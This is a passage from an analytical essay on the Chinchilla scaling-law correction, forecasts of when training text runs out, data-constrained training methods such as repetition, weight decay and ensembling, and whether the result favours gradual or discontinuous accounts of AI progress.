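PaLM appeared six days after Chinchilla, which was far too soon for Google to have retrained a large model in response, although *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) already compared the two models' results. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, DeepMind researchers estimated that a 140-billion-parameter version of PaLM could match the full model if it trained on 3 trillion tokens. Both versions need about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the smaller one should do slightly better, since the published fit gives it a loss of 1.89, compared with 1.92 for PaLM. However, 3 trillion tokens is more than all of MassiveText, so Google might have had to collect more text before training such a model.

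Google's next major language model, PaLM 2, followed the new approach. Synced (2023), another news site, reported that its developers now considered data at least as important as model size, and that the largest PaLM 2 was much smaller than PaLM but used more training compute. The *PaLM 2 Technical Report* describes the model's text collection as significantly larger than PaLM's, which had 780 billion tokens.

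*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter model in about 21 days on 2,048 graphics chips, using only public text. Most of the eleven months between Chinchilla and LLaMA therefore went to other work, such as deciding to build the model and preparing the data. If training compute doubled every six months, it grew about 3.6 times over that period, and this growth outweighed the gain from the correction while developers were still adopting it.

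DeepMind found the error and trained Chinchilla without outside help. The finding may also have stayed private for a while, even from Google. A commenter on *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* quoted a Google employee who said that staff learned of such results from Twitter, like everyone else.

Still, knowing about the error did not give DeepMind much of a lead. PaLM's compute was split between parameters and training data nearly as poorly as Gopher's, but PaLM used 4.3 times as much compute as Chinchilla. Narang and Chowdhery report that it beat earlier large models, including Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 English-language tasks. A competitor with enough money could make up for a bad split by buying more compute. Competitors could also easily copy the rule once DeepMind had published it, even though DeepMind did not release the model.

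Chinchilla therefore exposed an algorithmic overhang that one developer could use with existing resources. The overhang was too small, and spread too slowly, to put that developer far ahead.

### Untied shoelaces

An overhang worth a factor of 2 would matter more if it were a sign of others. Nardo argued in 2022 that the result should make people expect further algorithmic improvements, and so expect powerful AI sooner. A commenter, Felix Hofstätter, objected that the result might delay powerful AI, because progress would now depend on new ideas, which are less predictable than growth in compute.

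Nardo replied with an analogy. Suppose a friend reaches the halfway point of a marathon in 1 hour 30 minutes, and you expect her to finish in 4 hours. You then hear that she has been running with her shoelaces untied. You should now expect a faster finish, because her time is more impressive than it seemed and she may stop to tie them. Nardo added that someone who had not heard the halfway time should instead expect a slower finish after hearing about the shoelaces.

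The comments on *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* also show that the forecast depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Someone who extrapolates benchmark scores should expect a given ability sooner, because each unit of compute now achieves more, while someone who assumes that human-level AI needs as many parameters as the brain has synapses should expect human-level AI later, because training a model of that size properly now takes more compute. DeepMind estimates that a trillion-parameter model needs 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 80 times what the Kaplan rule implies. But the correction also weakens the case for holding the number of parameters fixed, because it showed that a smaller model can beat a larger one.

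A commenter called Paradiddle said the analogy was misleading. Everybody knows how to tie shoelaces, but nobody knows how to produce the algorithmic ideas that would improve language models, and research programmes can stall for long periods until someone has an insight. This objection hardly applies to the bad split, which DeepMind fixed with a single large training run once it had noticed the problem. It applies much more to the flaw Nardo had in mind, language models' need for enormous amounts of text, because noticing that flaw did not tell anyone how to fix it.

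Matt Goldenberg made a different objection. Finding a large improvement is evidence that large improvements exist, but it also leaves one fewer to find. Which effect is stronger depends on what one believed before the discovery.

A small example shows how. Suppose two people both expect three hidden errors in the standard training method, and each error has a 20% chance of coming to light by 2022. One of them is certain there are exactly three. If one error comes to light, that person expects two more, and if none does, three. The other thinks there is either one error or five, with equal probability. For this person, one discovery makes five errors about twice as likely as one:

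5 errors: 0.5 × (5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴) = 0.205

1 error: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.100

The expected number of errors still hidden is then 4 × 0.205/0.305, or about 2.7. If nobody had found an error, the same calculation would give about 2.2. Compared with finding nothing, the discovery therefore lowers the first person's estimate of how many errors remain and raises the second person's.

In 2022, the second person's uncertainty was well founded. Nardo pointed out that a mistaken scaling law can persist because it discourages the experiments that would disprove it. Developers who believed that training on more than 300 billion tokens was a poor use of compute had little reason to try it. Errors in other accepted rules could have gone unnoticed for the same reason. But the discovery gave laboratories a reason to check their rules, as Nardo expected them to, so errors of this kind probably became rarer afterwards.

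Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* distinguishes how much harder improvements become to find as researchers use up the easy ones from how far software is from its ultimate limits. One discovery reveals little about either. Developers could be very far from the limits and still find each improvement harder than the last.

### The comparison with human learning

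Nardo expected more improvements because people learn language from far less text than models do. Nardo argued that under Kaplan's laws, models mainly lacked parameters, and the brain was no reason to expect improvement because it has more parameters than any model. Under DeepMind's law, they mainly lacked data, and the brain shows that a system can learn from much less. Nardo listed eight implications of Chinchilla and was least confident in this one.

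Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, argued from the same fact that the current approach is too inefficient to scale to human-level general intelligence, because brains perform better on language tasks with orders of magnitude less data. Nardo saw that inefficiency as room for improvement, so the comparison alone does not establish how soon powerful AI will arrive.

Nardo's own assumptions allow a rough check of the comparison. A person encounters at most about 100,000 words a day, at 2 tokens a word, so fifty years of life come to:

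10⁵ × 2 × 365 × 50 = 3.65 × 10⁹ tokens

(A commenter noticed that Nardo's printed total is several hundred times too low.) Chinchilla trained on nearly 400 times as much text. With the re-estimated constants, the data term at 3.65 billion tokens is 0.66, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 2.48, no better than a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 25 billion tokens. Adults can do many things with language that such a model cannot, so a bigger network of the same kind would not explain how people learn.

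If a new method learned as much from one token as current methods learn from k tokens, with the same compute per token, it would reach any given loss with 1/k of the compute. Matching the human figure would therefore cut compute by a factor of nearly 400, compared with about 2 for the Chinchilla correction.

Treating 400 as the size of an overhang, however, ignores that people also learn by seeing, acting and talking with others, and that they start with a brain shaped by evolution. Nardo's second estimate counts the same number of words for every day of two million years of human ancestry. It comes to 1.46 × 10¹⁴ tokens, about 100 times what Chinchilla needed. Depending on the estimate, the model is either 400 times less efficient than a person or 100 times more efficient. Neither is a good measure, because the first leaves out evolution and the second treats evolution as if it were training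 on all our ancestors' conversations.

Cannell's claim about performance is also only partly right. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an average MMLU score of 34.5% for ordinary human raters and an estimated 89.8% for experts. Chinchilla scored 67.6%, between the two. It had learned something about law, medicine and many other subjects, while human experts usually know only a few of them well.

DeepMind's scaling runs used less than one full pass through the data, so the 20-to-1 ratio of training tokens to parameters gives the best use of compute when new text is plentiful. The experiments did not measure how little text a model could learn from, or how well repeated training on the same text would work for a developer who was short of it.

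Chinchilla also adds less to the argument than Nardo thought. Even Kaplan's loss formula did not imply that GPT-3's 300 billion tokens were enough. For GPT-3, the two terms inside the formula's brackets are about 78 for size and 60 for text, so unlimited text would still have lowered the predicted loss from 1.66 to 1.57. The 300 billion tokens were already about 80 times a person's lifetime supply, so the comparison with human learning was possible in 2020. The shortage of text also came partly from the bad split of compute between model size and text. In the re-estimated fit, the shortage accounts for 69% of GPT-3's loss above E, but only 49% in a compute-optimal model.

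The comparison with people is still good evidence that better learning methods are possible. It gives us reason to believe a large gain remains undiscovered, but it doesn't help us estimate when someone will find it or whether it will arrive all at once.

### Efficiency gains since 2022

Researchers have not reported another error of similar size in how compute is split between parameters and training tokens, and replications still put the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter for budgets like Gopher's. Goldenberg's point about one fewer gain has held up well for this kind of mistake.

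Later models were trained on many more tokens per parameter, which makes a model cheaper to use but takes more training compute to reach the same loss. This change therefore did not correct another error like the one Chinchilla found. Touvron and colleagues accepted the extra training compute for their smaller LLaMA models, and saw the 7-billion-parameter model keep improving even after a trillion tokens.

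Other methods also brought gains, and LLaMA provides early evidence of them. Its 13-billion-parameter version, trained on 1 trillion tokens with about a quarter of GPT-3's compute, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. A better split of compute between parameters and data cannot explain this alone. The re-estimated fit predicts a loss of 2.05 for the LLaMA model and 2.01 for GPT-3, so the smaller model should have been slightly worse. If both models had the best split for their loss, closing that gap would take roughly three times as much compute. Differences in data and architecture must have made up at least some of it. Touvron and colleagues filtered their web text and adopted several design changes published by other groups, including a new activation function and a different way of encoding word positions. The comparison is rough because benchmark scores do not track loss exactly.

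Mixture-of-experts designs later added to these gains, as did better web data, which was reportedly worth a factor of 10. Nardo was therefore right that substantial improvements remained, but they did not bring models close to human data-efficiency. Developers instead kept adding training text, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on more than twenty times as much as Chinchilla.

Gradualists can point out that these gains came from many groups over several years, and that developers combined them with steady growth in compute. Proponents of the discontinuity account can reply that the computers of 2022 could have trained much better models than anyone then knew how to train, so the correction left more performance unused than it released. Both points are right. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, the methods of three years later need only about a twentieth as much,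 so in hindsight every year has a large algorithmic overhang. A sudden jump would require developers to make several years of algorithmic progress at once, whereas the re-estimated gain from Chinchilla was worth five to eight months.

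## Estimating when training text runs out

The Kaplan rule made text look plentiful. Under it, a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 20,000 times the compute used to train PaLM, would need only about 4 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same run would need about 400 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would be best trained on 216 trillion tokens, and they urged laboratories to collect larger, high-quality datasets.

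The best-known early attempt to work out whether enough text exists is *chinchilla's wild implications*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist posted in July 2022. It concluded that laboratories were already close to running out.

### nostalgebraist's calculation

nostalgebraist worked from the published fit, under which no model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could beat Chinchilla at any size, because Gopher's data term (0.251) exceeds Chinchilla's whole loss above E (0.247). Extra parameters had little left to offer, and extra text had a lot.

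Under the published fit, the best use of PaLM's 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a model with 63 billion parameters trained on 6.7 trillion tokens. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens. In the post, nostalgebraist added up the large text collections that laboratories had described and got about 3.2 trillion tokens, only 36% more than DeepMind's MassiveText. On these figures, Google could not have trained the best model for that much compute even with every known collection.

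### The same calculation with better constants

The claim that no model trained on Gopher's text could match Chinchilla, whatever its size, depends on a margin of 0.004, which is smaller than the error from rounding the constants. With the unrounded constants, the data term for Gopher's text is 0.2206 and Chinchilla's two terms add up to 0.2274, so under the formula a model with about 120 trillion parameters would match Chinchilla. Nobody would build that model, because it would need about 370 times Chinchilla's compute.

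With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, the required size falls to the 2.2 trillion parameters mentioned earlier:

Chinchilla's loss above E: 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 0.1567

Data term for 300 billion tokens: 0.1321

482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.1567 − 0.1321 = 0.0246, so N ≈ 2.2 trillion

Training such a model would be a wasteful way to match Chinchilla, though a large company could have afforded it. The milder part of nostalgebraist's argument holds, because Gopher's data term (0.132) is still more than twice its size term (0.050).

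The estimate for PaLM's budget changes more:

| Estimate | Best parameters | Best tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Published fit, as printed | 63 billion | 6.7 trillion |
| Published fit, before rounding | 79 billion | 5.3 trillion |
| DeepMind's envelope method | 142 billion | 3.0 trillion |
| Re-estimated fit | 154 billion | 2.7 trillion |
| Re-estimated fit with the five odd runs restored | 285 billion | 1.5 trillion |

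The envelope row interpolates between two entries in the Chinchilla paper's table, 1.5 trillion tokens at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP and 3.7 trillion at 3.85 × 10²⁴. (The paper's text gives 4.2 trillion for the second entry. Scaling down from that figure gives 3.2 trillion tokens for PaLM, exactly nostalgebraist's total for known text.) The envelope method, which was already in the paper, therefore put PaLM's best training set at about half of nostalgebraist's figure. By that estimate, Google would have needed nearly all the known text, rather than twice as much as existed.

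Under the published fit, a compute-optimal run needs 3.2 trillion tokens once its budget reaches 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, only about a tenth more than Chinchilla's. Under the re-estimated fit, it needs that many tokens at 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over five times the first budget. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the better constants postpone the shortage by roughly a year. The total of 3.2 trillion turned out to be a much larger source of error.

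### Forecasts of exhaustion in 2023 and 2025

Nardo estimated when training would reach 3.2 trillion tokens. Across the 45 models Nardo had analysed, the number of training tokens had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, and that trend would reach 3.2 trillion in May 2025. If developers switched to the published fit in April 2022 while compute kept growing as before, the token count would reach that number in December 2023. After that, Nardo expected the token count to stay constant and all further compute to go into more parameters.

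These dates describe a typical model. The faster of the two trends doesn't reach the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla until about March 2023, a year after DeepMind announced Chinchilla. The largest training runs should therefore have hit the limit well before December 2023.

They passed 3.2 trillion tokens early and kept going. The counts below for 2023 and 2024 come from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI paper that its team revised in 2024. The counts for later years are the ones given above for open models.

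| Year | Model | Training tokens | Multiple of 3.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 0.4 |
| 2023 | PaLM 2 | about 4 trillion (estimate) | 1.3 |
| 2024 | DBRX | 12 trillion | 3.8 |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 4.7 |
| 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 11 |
| 2026 | GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | 8.9 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 10 |

Nardo had expected token counts to stall while models grew, but nearly the opposite happened over the next two years. The largest Llama 3 model Meta released in April 2024 had as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on more than ten times as much text.

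The 3.2 trillion tokens in nostalgebraist's total were text that laboratories had already gathered. The web held far more, so the total was not a limit. A few months later, in October 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 96 trillion words. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is 128 trillion tokens, or forty times nostalgebraist's total.

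The table also shows that published counts have not risen since Qwen3. Developers may be short of good text or may have found better uses for the compute. The counts don't show why, especially since they can include repeated and machine-written text, and several leading laboratories publish none.

### Stock, growth and demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected the growth of the stock of text and of the largest training set, and estimated when the second would catch up with the first. For text by ordinary internet users, they multiplied the world's population by the share of people online and assumed that each user writes a constant amount. They tested this model on submissions to the discussion site Reddit, where it fitted better than a plain exponential or S-shaped curve. They assumed that text by professionals, such as books and scientific papers, grows with the world economy, at 4% to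 5% a year.

For demand they made two projections. One extended the historical growth of training sets. The other started from forecasts of the largest affordable training run and applied the Chinchilla split. With D = 20N and C = 6ND, the required text is:

D = √(20C/6)

The square root matters. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text required grows only √5, or about 2.2 times a year.

The 2022 version made separate estimates for high-quality text and all other text, because developers then preferred carefully chosen text. The team counted text as high quality if it had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, professional editing or readers' votes. They estimated this stock at 4.6 to 17 trillion words, or roughly 6 to 23 trillion tokens, and expected training sets to exhaust it between 2023 and 2027, most likely before 2026. They expected all other text to run out between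 2030 and 2050.

Training sets outgrew the estimated stock of high-quality text roughly when the paper forecast they would. Llama 3 fell within the estimated range in 2024, and Qwen3 exceeded it in 2025. This did not stop developers, most likely for a reason listed among the paper's limitations. Automatic quality measures, it noted, might find good text inside low-quality sources. Developers now filter huge web archives this way, so the division between high-quality and low-quality text was less firm than the forecast required.

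By 2024, Villalobos and colleagues were comparing demand with the whole indexed web, adjusted for quality and repetition. They expected training sets to reach this effective stock, about 400 trillion tokens, in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal run on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers trained their largest models on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, they would reach the limit a year earlier, because at a fixed compute budget this takes √5 times as much text, which equals one year of growth in demand.

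A reader can check the forecast with a short formula. If S is the stock, D the largest training set, and each grows by a constant factor per year (g for the stock, h for training sets), the years remaining are:

t = ln(S/D) / (ln h − ln g)

For D, take xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of it had gone into pretraining with the Chinchilla split, the run would have needed √(20 × 5 × 10²⁶/6), or 41 trillion tokens. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at 3% a year. With h = 2.24 and g = 1.03:

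t = ln(400/41) / (0.805 − 0.030) ≈ 2.9 years

This gives a date of mid-2028, consistent with the forecast. The assumption about Grok 4 is generous, since developers now spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning. Less pretraining would make the date later.

The formula also explains why a large error in the estimated stock of text moves the forecast date by only a few years. A stock ten times larger adds only three years, and less if demand grows faster. Epoch AI has separately estimated that language datasets grow 3.7 times a year, a rate that would use up a tenfold surplus in under two years. Nostalgebraist and Nardo were wrong about the stock by a factor of about a hundred, which by the same logic would make them wrong about the date by four to six years.

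### Training on the same text again

Epoch AI's stock includes an allowance for repetition because developers can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023) measured how much repetition helps. The team trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for up to 1,500 epochs (passes through the text). For a fixed amount of compute, training for up to four epochs was almost as good as training on fresh text. The benefit of repetition then fell quickly, and by about 40 epochs more compute no longer helped.

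To put this into the loss formula, they replaced D with a smaller, effective number of tokens:

D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. R* is a fitted constant, about 15, that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. With four passes, R is 3 and the effective number of tokens is 3.7U. The effective number never exceeds about 16U.

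The formula gives 12 trillion effective tokens for four passes over nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion tokens. The compute-optimal amount of text grows roughly as the square root of compute, so 3.7 times as much text supports about 14 times as much compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, the limit would have arrived about 20 months later than a single-pass calculation suggests, even if the 2022 estimate of the stock had been right.

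A flaw of the formula is that repetition can never do harm in it. In the experiments, loss eventually rose when models had too many parameters or made too many passes, and Muennighoff and colleagues removed most such runs before fitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the Chinchilla formula, counted every repeated token as fresh, and added a penalty:

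penalty = P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with each extra pass and with the number of parameters per unique token, because a large model can memorise a small amount of text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. This version fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' data better than their own formula did.

The two laws give opposite advice on spending extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues would put slightly more of it into epochs than into parameters. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs once the budget is large. They trained the model that each law recommends for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP:

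| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

This is a clear win, but at a small compute budget. Muennighoff and colleagues had run their own test with 25 billion unique tokens and over 400 times as much compute. Their choice of 6.3 billion parameters and 9.7 epochs reached a loss of 2.359, against 2.376 for the Chinchilla formula's 8.7 billion parameters and 7.1 epochs. The margin is small, and the test did not include the much larger model that Lovelace and colleagues would have favoured.

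In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) explain part of the conflict. They compared each run on repeated text with a run of the same size and compute on fresh text. Repetition raised the loss by close to 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is the number of extra passes divided by the unique tokens per parameter. For a model that trains on 20 tokens per parameter in total, four passes give z = 0.6 and raise the loss by about 0.012 bits per byte. Sixteen passes give z = 12 and add 0.29. For comparison, Chinchilla beat Gopher by 0.04 bits per byte on GitHub code and by 0.11 on the Gutenberg books.

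A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in models with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in models with 300. When models were trained on the same text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It hardly changed when the text grew along with the model. For a fixed text, Chai and Xiong advise increasing parameters and epochs together until the loss stops improving, which happened at five or six epochs in their examples.

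All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones that might run out of text. Chai and Xiong fitted the formula for the half-value point to dense models with at most 361 million parameters. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the formula gives about 13 epochs if one counts only active parameters and about 6 if one counts them all. Large developers have had little need to test whether it holds at their scale. According to *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), they still typically train for a single epoch.

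### When compute is plentiful and text is not

If text does become the limit, developers will have compute to spare, and the 20-to-1 ratio won't help them decide how to use it. Kim and colleagues studied how low the loss can go when the text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They used only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, more epochs or more parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

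Much of the trouble came from setting weight decay too low. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, which discourages memorisation. Developers commonly set it to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models in the experiment was about 30 times higher. With this corrected, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues also found that raising weight decay to 1.0 reduced their penalty for repetition by about 70%.

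Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model. Combining larger models with larger ensembles lowered the estimated limit to a loss that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach. Running an ensemble takes more computation because every member has to process every token, but the team trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight models that size and kept 83% of the gain.

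The whole field had copied a setting that turned out to be wrong by a factor of 30, much as in the Chinchilla story. But this setting was close to right for the conditions in which developers had been using it, with plenty of fresh text and few repeats. If the factor of 5.17 held for the largest models, training text would run out about two years later at the rate of growth used above. Kim and colleagues' extrapolations suggest that the gain persists with more text, but their experiments used 200 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on.

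### Machine-written text

Models can also write new training text, and quantity is no obstacle. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

If developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, their output becomes more uniform and less like human writing. Mixing in human text reduces the damage. Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check answers and discard the wrong ones, leaving text that is better than the model's average output. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the limit, but in 2024 they did not know whether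 it would work as well where answers are hard to check.

A commenter on Nardo's essay, ESRogs, had described this approach in 2022. ESRogs expected developers to get past the limit by generating text and evaluating it before training on it, much as AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. ESRogs thought most of the work would go into designing those two steps. Nardo's essay also predicted that AI would master tasks with unlimited data sooner than tasks without it. For example, people can generate elementary mathematics problems indefinitely, but not high-school biology problems.

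If a developer has already trained a model on a specialised collection several times, synthetic text is useful when it helps more than another pass over that collection would, even if it is worse than human text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes developers using synthetic text as a substitute for repetition when text in the target field is scarce.

### What people inferred in 2022

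nostalgebraist took the shortage as a reason to think that language models were less likely to reach general intelligence, since scaling them would soon require text that did not exist. The conclusion needed two premises, that text would end near 3.2 trillion tokens and that ending there would leave a lot unlearned. The first was wrong by a wide margin. The better constants weaken the second, because the data term at 3.2 trillion tokens is 0.129 in the published fit and only 0.056 in the re-estimated one. With the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens, the re-estimated figure is below 0.01. Text could still limit models in ways that average loss hides, for instance in subjects about which people have written very little, but the formula on which nostalgebraist relied does not show an early barrier.

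Nardo concluded that once public text ran out, companies with private text, such as Facebook, Google and Apple, would gain power relative to those without it, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. ESRogs objected that Google owned DeepMind, but Nardo thought it might be illegal for Google to share users' data with it. Nardo also concluded that governments willing to seize their citizens' data would gain power relative to those that were not. Nardo saw a benefit in this, because only about a dozen organisations held such collections and a small group can coordinate more easily.

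This prediction has not had a proper test because its condition never occurred. The little evidence available goes against it. DeepSeek, which has no social network or messaging service, trained on 33 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, but they calculate that using all of it would delay exhaustion by only a year and a half. No single company could use all of it, since rival firms own different parts. Much of it is also low quality, and training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy.

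Others expected new methods to overcome the limit, and their prediction has held up best so far. Most of the early gains came from better filtering, which made ordinary web pages usable. This is a more modest advance than learning from text as efficiently as people do. Repeating data, stronger weight decay and ensembling are ready for use but have hardly been needed at the largest scale. Villalobos and colleagues changed their emphasis accordingly. In 2022 they warned that model growth might slow unless data efficiency improved drastically or new sources appeared. In 2024 they still expected public text to run out, but thought developers would probably manage without more of it.

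## Weighing the result between gradual and discontinuous accounts

It is fairer to compare how probable the result was under each account before anyone knew it, because people can usually make their theory fit a result they already know. A result that was twice as probable under one account as under the other doubles the odds on that account, but one that was equally improbable under both favours neither, however surprising it was.

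Christiano and Yudkowsky worked through a similar case in November 2021, less than five months before DeepMind announced Chinchilla. Their discussion shows fairly well which results were consistent with each account.

### The EfficientZero exchange

On 3 November, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. It extended the design of DeepMind's MuZero, which had scored higher, but only after 200 million frames. Yudkowsky said that if the improvement was real, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI. The improvement had come in the line of work that Yudkowsky thought closest to general intelligence, and into which DeepMind had put substantial effort.

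Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, calculated that EfficientZero's average scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky replied that a ratio of scores meant little. He wanted to know how many times more frames or computation the previous best method would need to match EfficientZero. Christiano agreed that the number of frames was the natural unit. Gwern Branwen guessed that the more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many, and Christiano suspected that the true number was higher.

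Christiano estimated that methods on this benchmark had improved about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain did not greatly surprise him. MuZero had never held the record for learning from so few frames. A small academic group held it, and EfficientZero combined a prediction method like theirs with MuZero's search. Christiano thought most academics would have expected the combination to win. The gain would have surprised him more if DeepMind had tried hard at the same problem in 2020 and failed. In that case, he might have given a new project of similar size only a 10% to 20% chance of a big advance.

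In his view, the probability of a jump depends on how fast the field was already moving, how many people had worked on the problem, and how directly they had aimed at it. The probability falls as a field gets more crowded but never reaches zero. He added that Yudkowsky could not gain much by citing single events to which Christiano gave 10%. Yudkowsky would have to give such events more than 10% himself, and his forecasts would then do worse than Christiano's in all the years when nothing dramatic happened.

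Yudkowsky objected that if this defence allows jumps in neglected areas, the decisive jump might come from one too. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on powerful AI coming out of mainstream, profitable research, and Christiano said that something like that was essential to it. Christiano considered language modelling in 2021 much more competitive than Atari, but still three or four orders of magnitude less competitive than the semiconductor industry. He expected the work that leads to transformative AI to be far more crowded than either.

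Neglect might explain the gain from EfficientZero, but it cannot explain the gain from Chinchilla, because training large language models was the main business of several rich laboratories and they all used the mistaken recipe. Chinchilla's gain was smaller, however, and Christiano had already described a gain of about that size as normal. When Yudkowsky asked whether his view allowed for a clever trick that halved training time, Christiano replied that this was "par for the course" when people at Google thought about architectures for a while. He did not expect that to tighten much over the next few years. The Chinchilla correction is now estimated to have given a similar gain, a factor of 1.6 to 2 for the models of the time.

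Discussing machine translation, Yudkowsky said that people can fail to notice an opportunity for arbitrarily long. He pictured a few hundred programmers applying existing techniques to new languages, or adding a small modification to beat the record by 1.2%. The laboratories that trained one model after another on about 300 billion tokens behaved rather like these programmers.

A small calculation shows how much the size of the gain can settle. Suppose a supporter of each account had written down, at the end of 2021, how large the biggest correction to the standard training recipe would be over the following year:

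| Compute-equivalent gain | Gradualist | Discontinuity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 | 75% | 65% | 1.15 |
| 3 to 10 | 22% | 20% | 1.1 |
| More than 10 | 3% | 15% | 0.2 |

The percentages are illustrative, but they follow Christiano's description of Yudkowsky as having the broader distribution, which leaves less probability for ordinary outcomes. The re-estimated gain falls in the top row and the published fit's gain of 3.9 for Gopher falls in the middle row, so both only slightly favour the gradualist account. A gain above 10 would have favoured the discontinuity account by five to one. Five years in the top row would double the odds on the gradualist account, so a long run of modest gains would be stronger evidence than Chinchilla alone.

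### The MMLU forecasts

Chinchilla's results can also be compared with forecasts that other people had published. In August 2021, machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The MMLU forecasts of 57.1% and 63.4% mentioned earlier came from this contest.

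| Model | Announced | MMLU score | Rise since the model above | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | mid-2020 | 43.9% | | |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 60.0% | 16.1 points | 0.9 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 67.6% | 7.6 points | about 2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | 18.8 points | 1.6 |

Chinchilla passed the 2023 forecast fifteen months early, which Hoffmann and colleagues called remarkable. But the forecasters had already underestimated progress before Chinchilla appeared. They expected the record to rise by 13 points between GPT-3 and June 2022, and Gopher alone raised it by 16, using only 1.6 times GPT-3's compute and the split between model size and training data that DeepMind later rejected.

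Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) gives the June 2022 record as 68%, which is Chinchilla's score rounded to the nearest percentage point, and shows it in the far tail of the forecasters' combined distribution. This may be partly because the contest's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, commented that without the limit, the result would have had perhaps a 40% chance of falling inside Lifland's 90% interval.

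The year's biggest surprise was on another benchmark, MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, scored 50.3%. PaLM had trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter, so the corrected split between parameters and data did not contribute to this result. On the other two benchmarks, progress was somewhat faster than forecast in video recognition and somewhat slower in resisting deliberately misleading images.

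Steinhardt made new forecasts in July 2022, after seeing how far the first ones had missed. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt's 2023 review, GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU fell at the 66th percentile of the new forecast, and the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st. The 2021 Hypermind forecast of 63.4% on MMLU was by then 23 points too low. One forecaster and two benchmarks make a small sample, but the pattern suggests that the slope of the first forecasts was too low. A forecaster could have raised the slope after 2022 without predicting any particular breakthrough. On MMLU, a straight line from GPT-3 to GPT-4 passes about 3 points above Chinchilla's score.

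### Years of progress at the earlier rate

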